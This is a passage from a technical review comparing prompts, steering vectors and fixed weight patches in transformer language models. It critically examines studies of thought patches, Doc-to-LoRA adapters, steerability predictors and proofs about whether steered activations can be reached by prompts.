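In a space with d dimensions, up to d inputs can be linearly independent. If a layer feeds 2,000 numbers to the MLP, one fixed patch can therefore be exact at 2,000 tokens, whatever effect the prompt had at each. The hash layer outputs 32 numbers, so one matrix can reproduce a prompt's effect at 32 tokens if their hashes are independent, as they almost always are. At a 33rd token, the patch's output has no useful relation to the right answer. A perfect fit to the tokens used for fitting (the calibration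 data) is therefore no evidence that the patch has captured anything about the prompt.

Tests on new queries are much more informative. Dherin and colleagues trained a single-block transformer on linear regression, fitted a patch to between 1 and 100 queries, and tested it on 100 others. The patch overfitted when they used few queries to fit it. As they used more, the gap in error between the two sets of queries narrowed, and the patched model's error on new queries approached that of the model with the examples in its prompt. This result is meaningful because the patch could have failed on the new queries, but it covers only one small model and one family of simple tasks.

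### Thought patches in Gemma

Mazzawi and colleagues tried the method on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For each example, they ran the model with an instruction and recorded the attention outputs in every layer. They then ran it without the instruction and fitted a patch to the differences, one layer at a time, keeping each patch in place while fitting the next. They used ten examples for most tasks and five for the capitals task, then tested the patched model on new items without the instruction.

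| Task | With the prompt (%) | With the patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Match countries and capitals | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The arithmetic result is impressive for ten examples, because the identity doesn't imply that a patch fitted to some sums will work on others. But the reported score slightly overstates how well the patch works, because Mazzawi and colleagues tested it on 20 new examples after each of ten fitting steps and reported the best of the ten scores.

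For translation, a BERT model scores how similar the answer is to the reference word, so 92.7 doesn't mean that 92.7% of the translations were right. We would need to know what an unrelated English word scores to judge the five-point loss. On capitals, where an answer is either right or wrong, the patch kept about 60% of the prompted model's accuracy. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results on translation and capitals together as "highly comparable" to prompting, which seems too generous for capitals.

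They also fitted a patch to an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. Toxicity was 90.5% in the original comments, 6.7% in the prompted model's rewrites and 6.2% in the patched model's. But the patched model's rewrites were less similar to the reference rewrites, scoring 62.2 against the prompted model's 68.1. Gemma is trained to be polite, so it might have answered a toxic comment politely without either the instruction or the patch. A toxicity score for the unpatched model without the instruction would show how much of the drop the patch caused.

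The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from a test with new information. The prompt was a made-up dictionary of keys and values, called M, and the model had to return the value for a given key. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the patch using a few wordings of the question, such as "the value of M["key"] is", then tested it on those and on others, such as asking what M stores under the key.

| Entries in the dictionary | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
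|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the fitted wordings (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 91 |
| Accuracy on other wordings (%) | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 79.1 | 53.0 | 42.7 |

With 32 entries, the patch lost more than half of its accuracy when only the phrasing changed. It still did far better than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time, so it had stored some of the dictionary in a form that worked for other questions. Still, anyone who saw only the 91% would have badly overestimated how well the patch replaced the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest stronger regularisation, which penalises large changes to the weights.

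### Longer answers

Most of these tasks need only a word or a number as an answer. Longer answers are harder to reproduce because the patch has to work at tokens that don't exist until the model generates them.

Errors also accumulate. If a patched model chooses the same next token as the prompted model 98% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of matching it for 50 tokens in a row. After a mismatch, the two models continue different texts. Even when the chosen tokens match, small errors in their activations remain, and attention carries them forward to later tokens. The fitting procedure doesn't prepare the patch for these errors, because both runs include the prompted model's answer, so the patched model only ever continues a correct answer during fitting.

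The prompt's effect may also change as the answer grows. Suppose attention is spread evenly over 10 prompt tokens and n tokens of other text. If p and t are the average vectors that attention takes from the prompt and from the text, the output is t without the prompt and (10p + nt)/(10 + n) with it. The difference is

δ = 10(p − t)/(10 + n)

which is half of p − t when n is 10 and a tenth of it when n is 90. If t stays about the same, the patch receives the same input at both points but has to make a change five times smaller at the second. No matrix can do that, and neither can any other function of the attention output alone. Real attention isn't uniform, and a trained model may keep attending strongly to its instructions, so the effect might be much smaller in practice. Still, a patch that works for one-word answers could easily be too strong for an essay.

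### Exact conversion in linearised attention

Chen and colleagues proved that, with linearised attention, one fixed patch can replace a prompt exactly for every input. This holds whether the layer drops the softmax or replaces it with a function that splits into a part for the query and a part for each earlier token.

The reason is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4. Linear attention multiplies each key by the query q and uses the result to weight the value, so the prompt contributes

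2 × (1 × q) + 4 × (2 × q) = 10q.

We can store the number 10 and delete the prompt. For any later query q, adding 10q gives exactly what the prompt would have given. When the keys and values are vectors, the stored number becomes a matrix, the sum of the outer products of each key and its value. Chen and colleagues add one such matrix to each attention layer, plus a second term if the layer normalises its output.

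They also explain why no setting of the layer's existing weights can reproduce the prompt's matrix for every text. Those weights act only by multiplying the text's vectors, so if those vectors are all zero, the weights contribute nothing, while the prompt's matrix would generally remain.

The researchers tested the conversion in a 12-layer linear-attention model on letter sequences in which, for example, the letter that first followed "a" had to follow it every time. The model was right 99.95% of the time when the prompt showed these pairings, 2.23% without the prompt, and 99.95% after conversion. Unlike the fits to Gemma, this result doesn't depend on which queries the researchers tried, because the proof covers every query.

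The argument fails for softmax attention. Take the same two prompt tokens and one token of text with key 0 and value 0. The prompt now contributes

(2e^q + 4e^(2q)) / (1 + e^q + e^(2q))

which is 2 when q is 0, about 3.15 when q is 1, and never more than 4. This isn't a multiple of q, and it changes when we add more text, because the text's tokens also appear in the denominator. *Switching Linear Attention* describes the same trade-off in terms of memory. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) points out that linear attention compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas softmax attention stores every key and value, so its memory grows with the text.

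We can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect on softmax attention for every later query by storing the keys and values of all the prompt's tokens as extra fixed parameters, given suitable handling of positions. But this hardly replaces the prompt, since the model attends to the stored vectors just as it attended to the prompt. Whether "one fixed change" can be exact therefore depends on what we count as a change and how large it may be.

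For a softmax model, Chen and colleagues could only approximate the prompt's effect. In GPT-2, removing the prompt changed the output scores by 16.56%, and adding the converted terms reduced this to 9.17%. After they converted the sentence "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington", the model completed "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, whereas without the sentence it had named a cryptocurrency exchange. The approximation may be better for long prompts. According to *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), softmax and linear attention become more alike as prompts get longer, if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Inputs from ordinary text are unlikely to meet that condition.

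Even with linear attention, a fixed change to the MLP generally doesn't reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. In the simplified version that Dherin and colleagues analyse, suppose a token x has the query 3x and, with no other text around it, the attention output 2x. A prompt with the stored number 10 adds 30x to that output. This is 15 times 2x, so adding 15W to the MLP weights W is exact for every x. Now suppose some earlier text raises the unprompted output to 5x. The prompt still adds 30x, but this is only 6 times 5x, so the right change is 6W. The right change depends on the earlier text, so no fixed patch is exact in both cases.

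### Trained replacements for documents

Researchers can train a patch to reproduce the prompted model's answers instead of fitting it to attention outputs. In context distillation, a model without the context learns to imitate the same model with the context. The trained part is often a LoRA adapter, which adds low-rank matrices to some of the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

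In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make such an adapter for Gemma 2 2B. Each method added a rank-8 matrix to the last matrix of each MLP. The adapted model then had to answer questions about a short passage from the SQuAD dataset without seeing the passage. The researchers scored its answers by word overlap with the reference answers, then divided that score by the same model's score with the passage in its prompt.

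| How they made the adapter | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the test question itself | 0.988 |
| Generated from the passage by a second network | 0.866 |
| Trained on 100 other questions about the passage | 0.650 |
| Trained on 50 other questions | 0.601 |
| Trained on 20 other questions | 0.506 |

The top row shows the trained counterpart of a token-patch. Each question has its own adapter, trained on the prompted model's answer to that question. With this adapter, the model answers the question almost as well as it does with the passage in its prompt. When an adapter is used on questions it wasn't trained on, the score drops to 0.650 or less.

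The adapters in the second row also have rank 8 and change the same matrices, but they score 0.866. They come from the second network, called a hypernetwork, which was trained on millions of other passages and outputs an adapter for a new passage in under a second. So better fixed adapters existed, and training on 100 questions failed to find them. The mainexplanation for the lower score is therefore not that a rank-8 change is too small to hold a passage. A method's failure to find a good fixed patch is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

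The adapter's size matters to some extent. In a larger test, raising the rank from 8 to 16 increased the hypernetwork's score from 0.814 to 0.896 on SQuAD and from 0.655 to 0.711 on DROP, a dataset that requires some calculation. It made little difference on a third dataset. For long documents, Charakorn and colleagues split the text into chunks and gave each chunk its own rank-8 adapter, so the combined adapter grows with the document, as the stored keys and values do. This let a model with an 8,000-token limit find a four-digit number hidden in about 40,000 tokens almost every time.

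On more realistic long documents, the hypernetwork's adapters scored 0.857 on one set of questions but only 0.481 and 0.534 on two others. Adapters trained on the test question itself scored at least 0.9 on all three sets. The identity holds for all three, so it can't explain why a fixed replacement worked on one set and lost about half of the performance on the others.

A fixed patch can also hurt performance where a prompt would not. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the same questions. The model scored 0.201 with this sentence in its prompt, mostly from what it already knew, but 0.096 with an adapter generated from the sentence. A model can give an irrelevant prompt little attention, but an adapter changes the computation at every token. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork came to rely on every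 question being about the document, as was the case throughout its training. The problem isn't inevitable, since adapters trained directly on ten questions didn't have it.

Several other groups are working on this approach. *SHINE* (2026) trains a hypernetwork partly by making it produce adapters from which the model can reconstruct the original text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter for all layers jointly and trains it to imitate the prompted model. *vSFT* (2026) lists extensions to code repositories and agents' skills, and itself uses generated adapters to update an agent from a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. *Latent Merger* (2026) addresses how to combine adapters made separately. We can put two documents in a prompt one after the other, but two adapters need some method of combining them, and keeping a separate adapter for each document makes their total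 size grow with every document.

### Vectors, low-rank matrices and full fine-tuning

A low-rank matrix may be able to reproduce a prompt's effect even if a fixed vector can't, and unrestricted fine-tuning may be able to reproduce it even if neither can. A result about one of these methods doesn't automatically apply to the others.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) treats adding a fixed vector as a special case of a weight change. It is the most limited case, because the vector pushes every token in the same direction by the same amount. A rank-1 matrix can vary the amount from token to token. A rank-8 matrix can combine eight directions in different proportions at different tokens, and full fine-tuning can change every matrix with no limit on rank.

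More flexible changes to activations aren't simply the next step in this ordering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying a block's output by a trained matrix can do things that retraining the MLP's output weights can't, and the reverse. For example, a one-dimensional block that outputs x + ReLU(x) gives 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Doubling the output gives 4 and −2, which changing the MLP's output weight can't do because the MLP contributes nothing at x = −1. Doubling that weight instead gives 3 and −1, which rescaling the output can't do. The paper also shows that small changes to weights and activations have closely related effects, but this is a first-order approximation and may fail for large changes.

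Their experiments indicate how much each kind of change can achieve with the same training data, though they didn't involve replacing prompts. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points lower with one trained vector per layer than with full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The gap was much larger on some tasks. On ListOps, a long-context task, Qwen 3 4B reached 77.1% with full fine-tuning, 78.0% with a rank-8 LoRA adapter and only 65.3% with one vector per layer.

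*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. On school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 29.3% to 86.5% with full training, 85.4% with rank-4 LoRA and 79.9% with one vector per layer. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, the vectors and full training both reached 87.2%.

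Fixed vectors can evidently raise scores a lot, though part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. An answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, and the untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1%, probably because of missing boxes more than poor arithmetic. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vectors amplified reasoning skills the models already had. If so, a vector's success depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and we should expect it to do worse at supplying new facts, such as the entries of a made-up dictionary.

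This also makes the thought patch's 47.6% on capitals harder to interpret. Perhaps no fixed change of that form can do much better, or perhaps one can, but least squares on five examples didn't find it, just as training on 100 questions missed the better adapters for SQuAD. Training a LoRA adapter to imitate the prompted model on half of the world's countries and testing it on the other half would help distinguish these possibilities.

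## Evidence from measuring prompts and steering vectors

Fixed vectors steer models well towards some behaviours and badly towards others. The identity can't explain this difference, because it holds in the same way for every behaviour. An exact token-patch exists both for a prompt that asks for emojis and for one that asks for a warning, yet Fan and colleagues found it harder to steer models towards emojis.

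The context vector δ differs between prompts, and the identity contains δ but doesn't determine its value. A steering vector adds the same v at every token, so how well it can reproduce a prompt's effect depends on how much δ varies between tokens and between inputs.

Suppose that three prompts change the attention output at four tokens as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
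| Prompt A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Prompt B | (8, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Prompt C | (2, 6) | (2, −6) | (2, 6) | (2, −6) |

The average change is (2, 0) in every row, so that is the best fixed vector for each prompt. It reproduces prompt A exactly, but it misses 75% of the total squared change for B and 90% for C. We could reproduce B by letting the vector's strength vary from token to token, but not C, because its changes point in different directions. The identity supplies an exact patch in all twelve cases, so it doesn't reveal these differences.

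A vector might also produce a behaviour without imitating the prompt, so a large spread in δ doesn't prove that a behaviour is hard to steer. Researchers have to measure both what prompts do inside a model and how well vectors produce the behaviour.

### How unevenly prompts act

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that a model had written when instructed to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and ran the model on them with and without the instruction. They then subtracted the activations without the instruction from those with it. The difference is the instruction's total effect on the residual stream up to a chosen layer, including δ from each layer up to that point and its effects through the MLPs.

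In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction shifted some tokens strongly and hardly affected others. The largest shifts tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have become more or less sycophantic. The effect was similarly uneven for other traits and models.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore replaced the usual h + αv with

h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

The vector v still has one direction, but λ(h) sets the strength for each token from its activation h. The vector w and the number c are learned in training. For example, let v = (1, 0), w = (0, 1), c = −1 and α = 1. A token with activation (3, 5) has a strength of 4 and receives (4, 0), while a token with activation (3, 1) has a strength of 0 and receives nothing.

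This formula can imitate prompt B above, but only if the strength of the prompt's shift to a token's activation can be predicted from that activation. Heyman and Vandeputte explicitly assume this, and they also assume that all the shifts share one direction.

The steering vectors were trained in two ways. One method minimises the squared difference from the prompted model's activations. The other makes the prompted model's response as likely as possible and lets the activations differ.

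### Persona traits

In one set of tests, Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Stronger steering usually makes responses less coherent, so they adjusted each method's strength until its responses were about as coherent as the prompted model's. The table gives the average trait scores at those strengths. The vectors in the top row are average differences in activations, and all the others were trained on the prompted model's activations.

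| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at one layer, from averages | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector at one layer, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength at one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vector at every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength at every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

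Token-specific strengths helped a lot at one layer. With a vector at every layer, most of that advantage disappeared, and fixed vectors beat the prompt on two of the three models. The uneven effect of prompts therefore doesn't prevent fixed vectors from working. Steering may have had a slight advantage because the training data included only responses in which the prompt had succeeded.

The top two rows use the same kind of intervention, but training raised the scores by 14 to 29 points. As with fixed patches, a poor result may come from the method used to find the vector.

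Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's internal effect, which helps explain why fixed vectors did so well. At each token, they divided the distance between the method's shift and the prompt's shift by the size of the prompt's shift. This relative error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an unsteered model.

For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, fixed vectors at a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers. Fixed vectors at every layer also had low errors. Later layers apparently turn a uniform change into an uneven one that looks more like the effect of a prompt. The token-specific method at every layer was the most accurate. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the prompted model's activations more closely than other wordings of the same instruction did.

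Heyman and Vandeputte interpret an average relative error above 1 as meaning that steering is less faithful to the prompt than no steering. This may be too harsh, because tokens that the prompt barely affects can dominate the average. Suppose a prompt shifts four tokens by 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the same direction. The best fixed vector shifts each token by 2, so its relative errors are 0.67, 1, 3 and 3, which average about 1.9. Yet it removes 43% of the total squared error that remains without steering.

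### Format instructions and other concepts

Steering did worse on format instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in JSON. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions when they were in the prompt. The best steering method reached 71.9% without the prompt, and fixed vectors at every layer reached at most 50.4%. A fixed vector at one layer reached 13.4%, hardly better than the unsteered model's 11.4%.

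The results for smaller models were closer:

| | Prompt (%) | Best steering alone (%) | Prompt and token-specific vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

The middle column makes steering look somewhat better than it is, because it gives the best of several methods for each model. The last column uses one method throughout, with the vector at a single layer, and the results are better than with the prompt alone on all four models. The vector must therefore have some effect that the prompt doesn't already have.

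Some of the format instructions contain a specific number or phrase, such as the number of sections to write. A single vector for "write several sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five instruction types like this, the gap between prompting and the best steering method on Gemma-2-9B halved, with prompting at 85.4% and steering at 78.7%.

AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each model, scores responses from 0 to 2 on how well they express a given concept while remaining fluent and relevant. On Gemma-2-9B, the token-specific method at every layer scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.871 and 0.731. The steered 9B model expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompted one, but its answers were less relevant to the question. A stronger language model wrote the benchmark's training responses,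 which may also have helped the steering methods.

The method of building the vector made a much larger difference. A fixed vector at one layer of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.322 when built from average activations and 0.903 when Heyman and Vandeputte trained it to match the prompted activations. Token-specific strengths did not improve the score in this case (0.900).

### Faithful activations and successful behaviour

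Matching the prompted activations more closely did not always improve behaviour, which suggests that steering does not work only by imitating prompts. For persona traits, training on activations worked better than training on responses, with trait scores of 74.7 and 45.0 when using token-specific strengths at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For format instructions on Gemma-2-9B, training on activations worked worse, scoring 47.5% compared with 66.1% for training on responses.

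Heyman and Vandeputte found that for several format instructions, the error in the activations barely fell during training. A single direction probably can't reproduce what those prompts do, as with prompt C in the example. Such a vector can still make the model follow the instruction in some other way, so the spread of δ limits how well a vector can imitate a prompt more directly than it limits how well the vector can steer the model.

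When applied at every layer, the fixed and token-specific methods both came close to the prompted activations, but their vectors pointed in quite different directions. Closely matching the activations therefore doesn't show which vectors the prompt actually adds, because many different vectors can produce a similar result, as with token-patches.

### Matching an added token exactly

Heyman and Vandeputte fitted their vectors to data. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove when a vector can exactly match a prompt's effect on an attention head. They compare appending a token to the prompt with adding a displacement to the vector of the last existing token.

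A token's key determines how much attention a query gives it, and its value is what it contributes to the output. Suppose that, for some query, the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the added token has weight 3 and value 6. Together they have a total weight of 4 and a weighted average value of 5. If the displacement gives the last token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, the head's output is the same as with the added token. If the rest of the text has weight 4 and value 1, that output is 3 in both cases.

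The proof requires a direction that changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. This requirement is mild because a head's value usually has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many directions leave the value unchanged. Like the identity, the result therefore holds for almost any added token, so we can't use it to tell which behaviours steer well.

Zhu and Zhu also ask whether the same displacement still works when the query changes, which is more informative. In the example, another query might give the two original tokens equal weights. Their average value would then be 4, but the displaced token would still have a value of 5.

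The match is guaranteed for queries that leave the relevant attention scores unchanged relative to one another. With one added token and one displaced token, at most two directions of change in the query can affect the match. A query with 128 numbers can therefore change in at least 126 independent directions without breaking it. But an ordinary change in the query will nearly always have some component in the other two directions, and the resulting error is at most proportional to the size of that component.

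Each token added or displaced can introduce another direction that matters, so 127 prompt tokens and one displaced token can introduce 128. The proof then guarantees a match only at the query we built the displacement for, which is much like a token-patch.

Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples with the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B. As they added prompt tokens or displaced more tokens, the query could safely change in fewer directions. They also fitted a displacement to four prompt tokens and then moved the query away from its original value. The error was very small while the query stayed within the safe directions and grew as it moved outside them. In a separate comparison, errors tended to be larger with longer prompts and more displaced tokens.

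These tests could have failed, because the model's real attention includes normalisation and position information that the theory leaves out. However, Zhu and Zhu moved the queries artificially, so their distance test doesn't show how far queries in ordinary text move from the safe directions.

The theory also assumes that the vectors of all the other tokens stay fixed. In a real model, a change at one layer alters the queries, keys and values at later layers. A layer also has many heads, and the same displacement has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which each head has a suitable displacement but no single displacement works for both. In other cases, the errors in different heads cancel, so the layer's output can match even though the individual heads' outputs don't.

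### Steering only at the start

A prompt influences the model through text at the start, whereas most steering methods add their vector at every new token. Because of this difference, Zhu and Zhu tried adding an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or only at the first five positions from there.

In tests on four models and five tasks, these brief interventions often kept much of the control that continuous steering provides and did less damage to general ability. They also affected the format of final answers that came after long mathematical reasoning. Some steering failures may therefore come from adding the vector at too many tokens, which fits the finding that prompts leave many tokens almost unchanged.

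One useful prediction of the theory is that a push at one token can replace weaker pushes at several tokens if we multiply its strength by the ratio of the total attention on those tokens to the attention on that one. If two tokens get 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention, pushing only the first requires four times the strength. When Zhu and Zhu replaced pushes at 128 positions with one push in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the lowest average error of the strengths they tried.

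Zhu and Zhu's theorem is less closely connected to their behavioural results, because the behavioural tests used vectors from average differences rather than the displacements in the proof. They describe the two as highly correlated in the main text, but their appendix reports only "partial directional alignment". They also don't know whether the effect lasts because early steering changes the stored activations or because it changes the first words of the response, which the model then continues.

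Which method worked better also depended on the task. Prompting did well on positive sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering was stronger on refusing harmful requests and giving the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt for plain text has to counteract that tendency. If so, part of the difference comes from the model's default behavior, which the identity takes as given.

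### Predictors of steerability

Other researchers have looked for measurements that predict whether a vector will work. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that success depended mainly on the dataset, meaning the behaviour and the questions used to test for it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues followed this up in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), where they steered Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes.

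Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues also built vectors for each dataset from seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pointed in very different directions, but they performed similarly. This is further evidence that the dataset matters more than the exact direction.

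Their main predictor is directional agreement. For each example, they subtract the activations for the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from the activations for the answer that does. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, and directional agreement is the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. If two examples both have a difference of (1, 0), the agreement is 1. If their differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is still (1, 0), but the agreement is only 0.32. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

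Steering also worked better when the vector separated the two kinds of answer more clearly. Braun and colleagues measured this separation by projecting the activations onto the line through the two groups' averages and expressing the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

Too few examples are probably not the main cause of poor steering. Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, that for most datasets, a vector from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. The experiments used 250 examples. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The more steerable datasets also had larger activation differences, which may produce longer steering vectors, so some of their larger effects could come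 from the length of the vectors.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance of the activations within the two groups. The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

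| Predictor | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Dimension of the set of differences | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Directional agreement doesn't depend on the length of the vector, so length can't be the whole explanation. With all the models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for about 58% of its variation. This is a strong result for such a simple measure, but it covers only multiple-choice questions and vectors built from averages.

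Bhattarai and Alhanai interpret the result differently from Braun. They generated artificial activations with a known feature direction and found that the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the average difference recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). On this view, a good direction may exist that averaging has missed when steering fails, whereas on Braun's view there may be no good single direction to find. Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that averaging often misses good directions, at least for persona traits and AxBench concepts, because trained fixed vectors did far better than averages at a single layer. For some format instructions, single directions seem more likely to be inherently limited.

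None of these predictors measures the spread of δ. The paired texts differ only in the answer, and the researchers read the activations at that answer, whereas δ is the effect of a context on a later token. The spread of δ is still a reasonable candidate for explaining steerability, but the support is indirect. A direct test would measure δ across many tokens and inputs for each of Fan and colleagues' 150 concepts, then check whether its spread predicts steering success.

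Steering also depends on the later layers responding to the vector in the right way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured this by applying a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and recording the share of prompts for which this gave the right next token. Across 24 matched pairs of answer types, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect, depending on the model. For example, a vector for a continent raised the target answer's probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B, while vectors for odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01.

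In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered the right answers from the activations more than 70% of the time, but Billa's shortcut recovered none of them. Steering had no effect in those layers and worked only in the late ones. The middle layers contained the information, but in a form that couldn't be used by adding a vector.

These correlations are high partly because the predictor and the steering effect both concern the model's output score for a single token. Across a more varied set of tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The measure may be useful for choosing a layer or comparing similar concepts, but it isn't yet a general test of steerability.

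Predicting the outcome for a single response is harder. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues, from experiments on 100 concepts, that overall trends are visible but individual outcomes remain unpredictable. Fan and colleagues waited until the response had begun, then compared the model's early activations with and without steering. They trained a classifier on 1.4 million steered responses, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.7 (1 is perfect) on new concepts. Individual outcomes are therefore partly predictable once we can see how the vector changes the model's early activations.

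### Does the identity earn its keep?

Heyman and Vandeputte's work gives defenders of the identity a good reply, which is that even a trivial algebraic fact can suggest good experiments. They cite Dherin and colleagues' result that prompts, steering and fine-tuning can all be written as low-rank weight changes, and they present their own framework as an extension of this view. They treat a prompt as a kind of steering that the model performs on itself, which leads them to measure that steering and look for a simpler version of it.

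The identity deserves some credit for this, but not as an explanation of steerability. The measurements involve no weight change, and researchers were asking these questions before the identity appeared. Braun and colleagues released their paper in May 2025, two months before the first Google paper, and Zhu and Zhu don't cite the Google papers.

Heyman and Vandeputte also had to add assumptions that aren't part of the identity. They assumed that a prompt shifts activations in one direction and that the size of the shift can be inferred from each token's activation. These assumptions made their method testable, but they turned out to be wrong for some format instructions.

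## Whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state

We can always write a prompt's effect as a change to activations, as Heyman and Vandeputte did. When someone adds a steering vector to a model's activations, it is less obvious whether a prompt could have put the model in the same state.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can reproduce a steered activation. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. The function that maps each prompt to the activation it produces is not surjective, and steering almost always produces an activation that it doesn't reach.

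### Countable prompts and continuous activations

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so we could in principle number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activations are lists of real numbers, which vary continuously, so we can't number all possible activations this way.

Suppose an activation is a single number, and a model has only three possible prompts, which produce activations of 1, 2.5 and 4. Adding v to the first activation gives 1 + v, which matches another prompt's activation only if v is exactly 1.5 or 3. If we draw v from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting either value is zero. It is still zero with a longer list of prompts, even an infinite one. "Almost surely" means with probability one, so the steered activation here almost surely matches no prompt's activation.

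But researchers usually build steering vectors from average activations instead of drawing them at random, so v depends on the same weights as the states it might reach. If each average covered only one prompt, with activations of 2.5 and 1, then v would be 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and adding it to the second prompt's state would give exactly the first's. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each group. They also assume that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a group. This last condition seems too strong, since chat prompts usually start with the same marker, but a weaker one would probably be enough.

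The proof for these difference-of-means vectors relies on real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1. ReLU is not real-analytic, and it is zero for every negative number but positive for every positive one. A transformer with smooth activation functions is real-analytic in its weights.

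In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) used this fact to prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last tokens. They treated the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights, and found a setting where it isn't zero. The distance can therefore be zero only for a set of weights with no volume, which random initialisation almost surely avoids. They also proved that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into this set. In about 5 billion comparisons between real prompts, they found no two with the same activation.

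Mishra and colleagues add the steering vector to one of the two terms in this distance and again find weights for which the distance isn't zero. They also consider a vector chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one token. In that case, the steered and prompted runs almost surely diverge at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues' result is consistent with Zhu and Zhu's proof that a displacement can exactly match the effect of an added token on an attention head. Zhu and Zhu start with the prompt and choose a displacement, which can take any value. Mishra and colleagues start with the vector and look for a prompt, but the available prompts can't match every vector.

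### The inversion test

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof comes with an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. This works because an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it.

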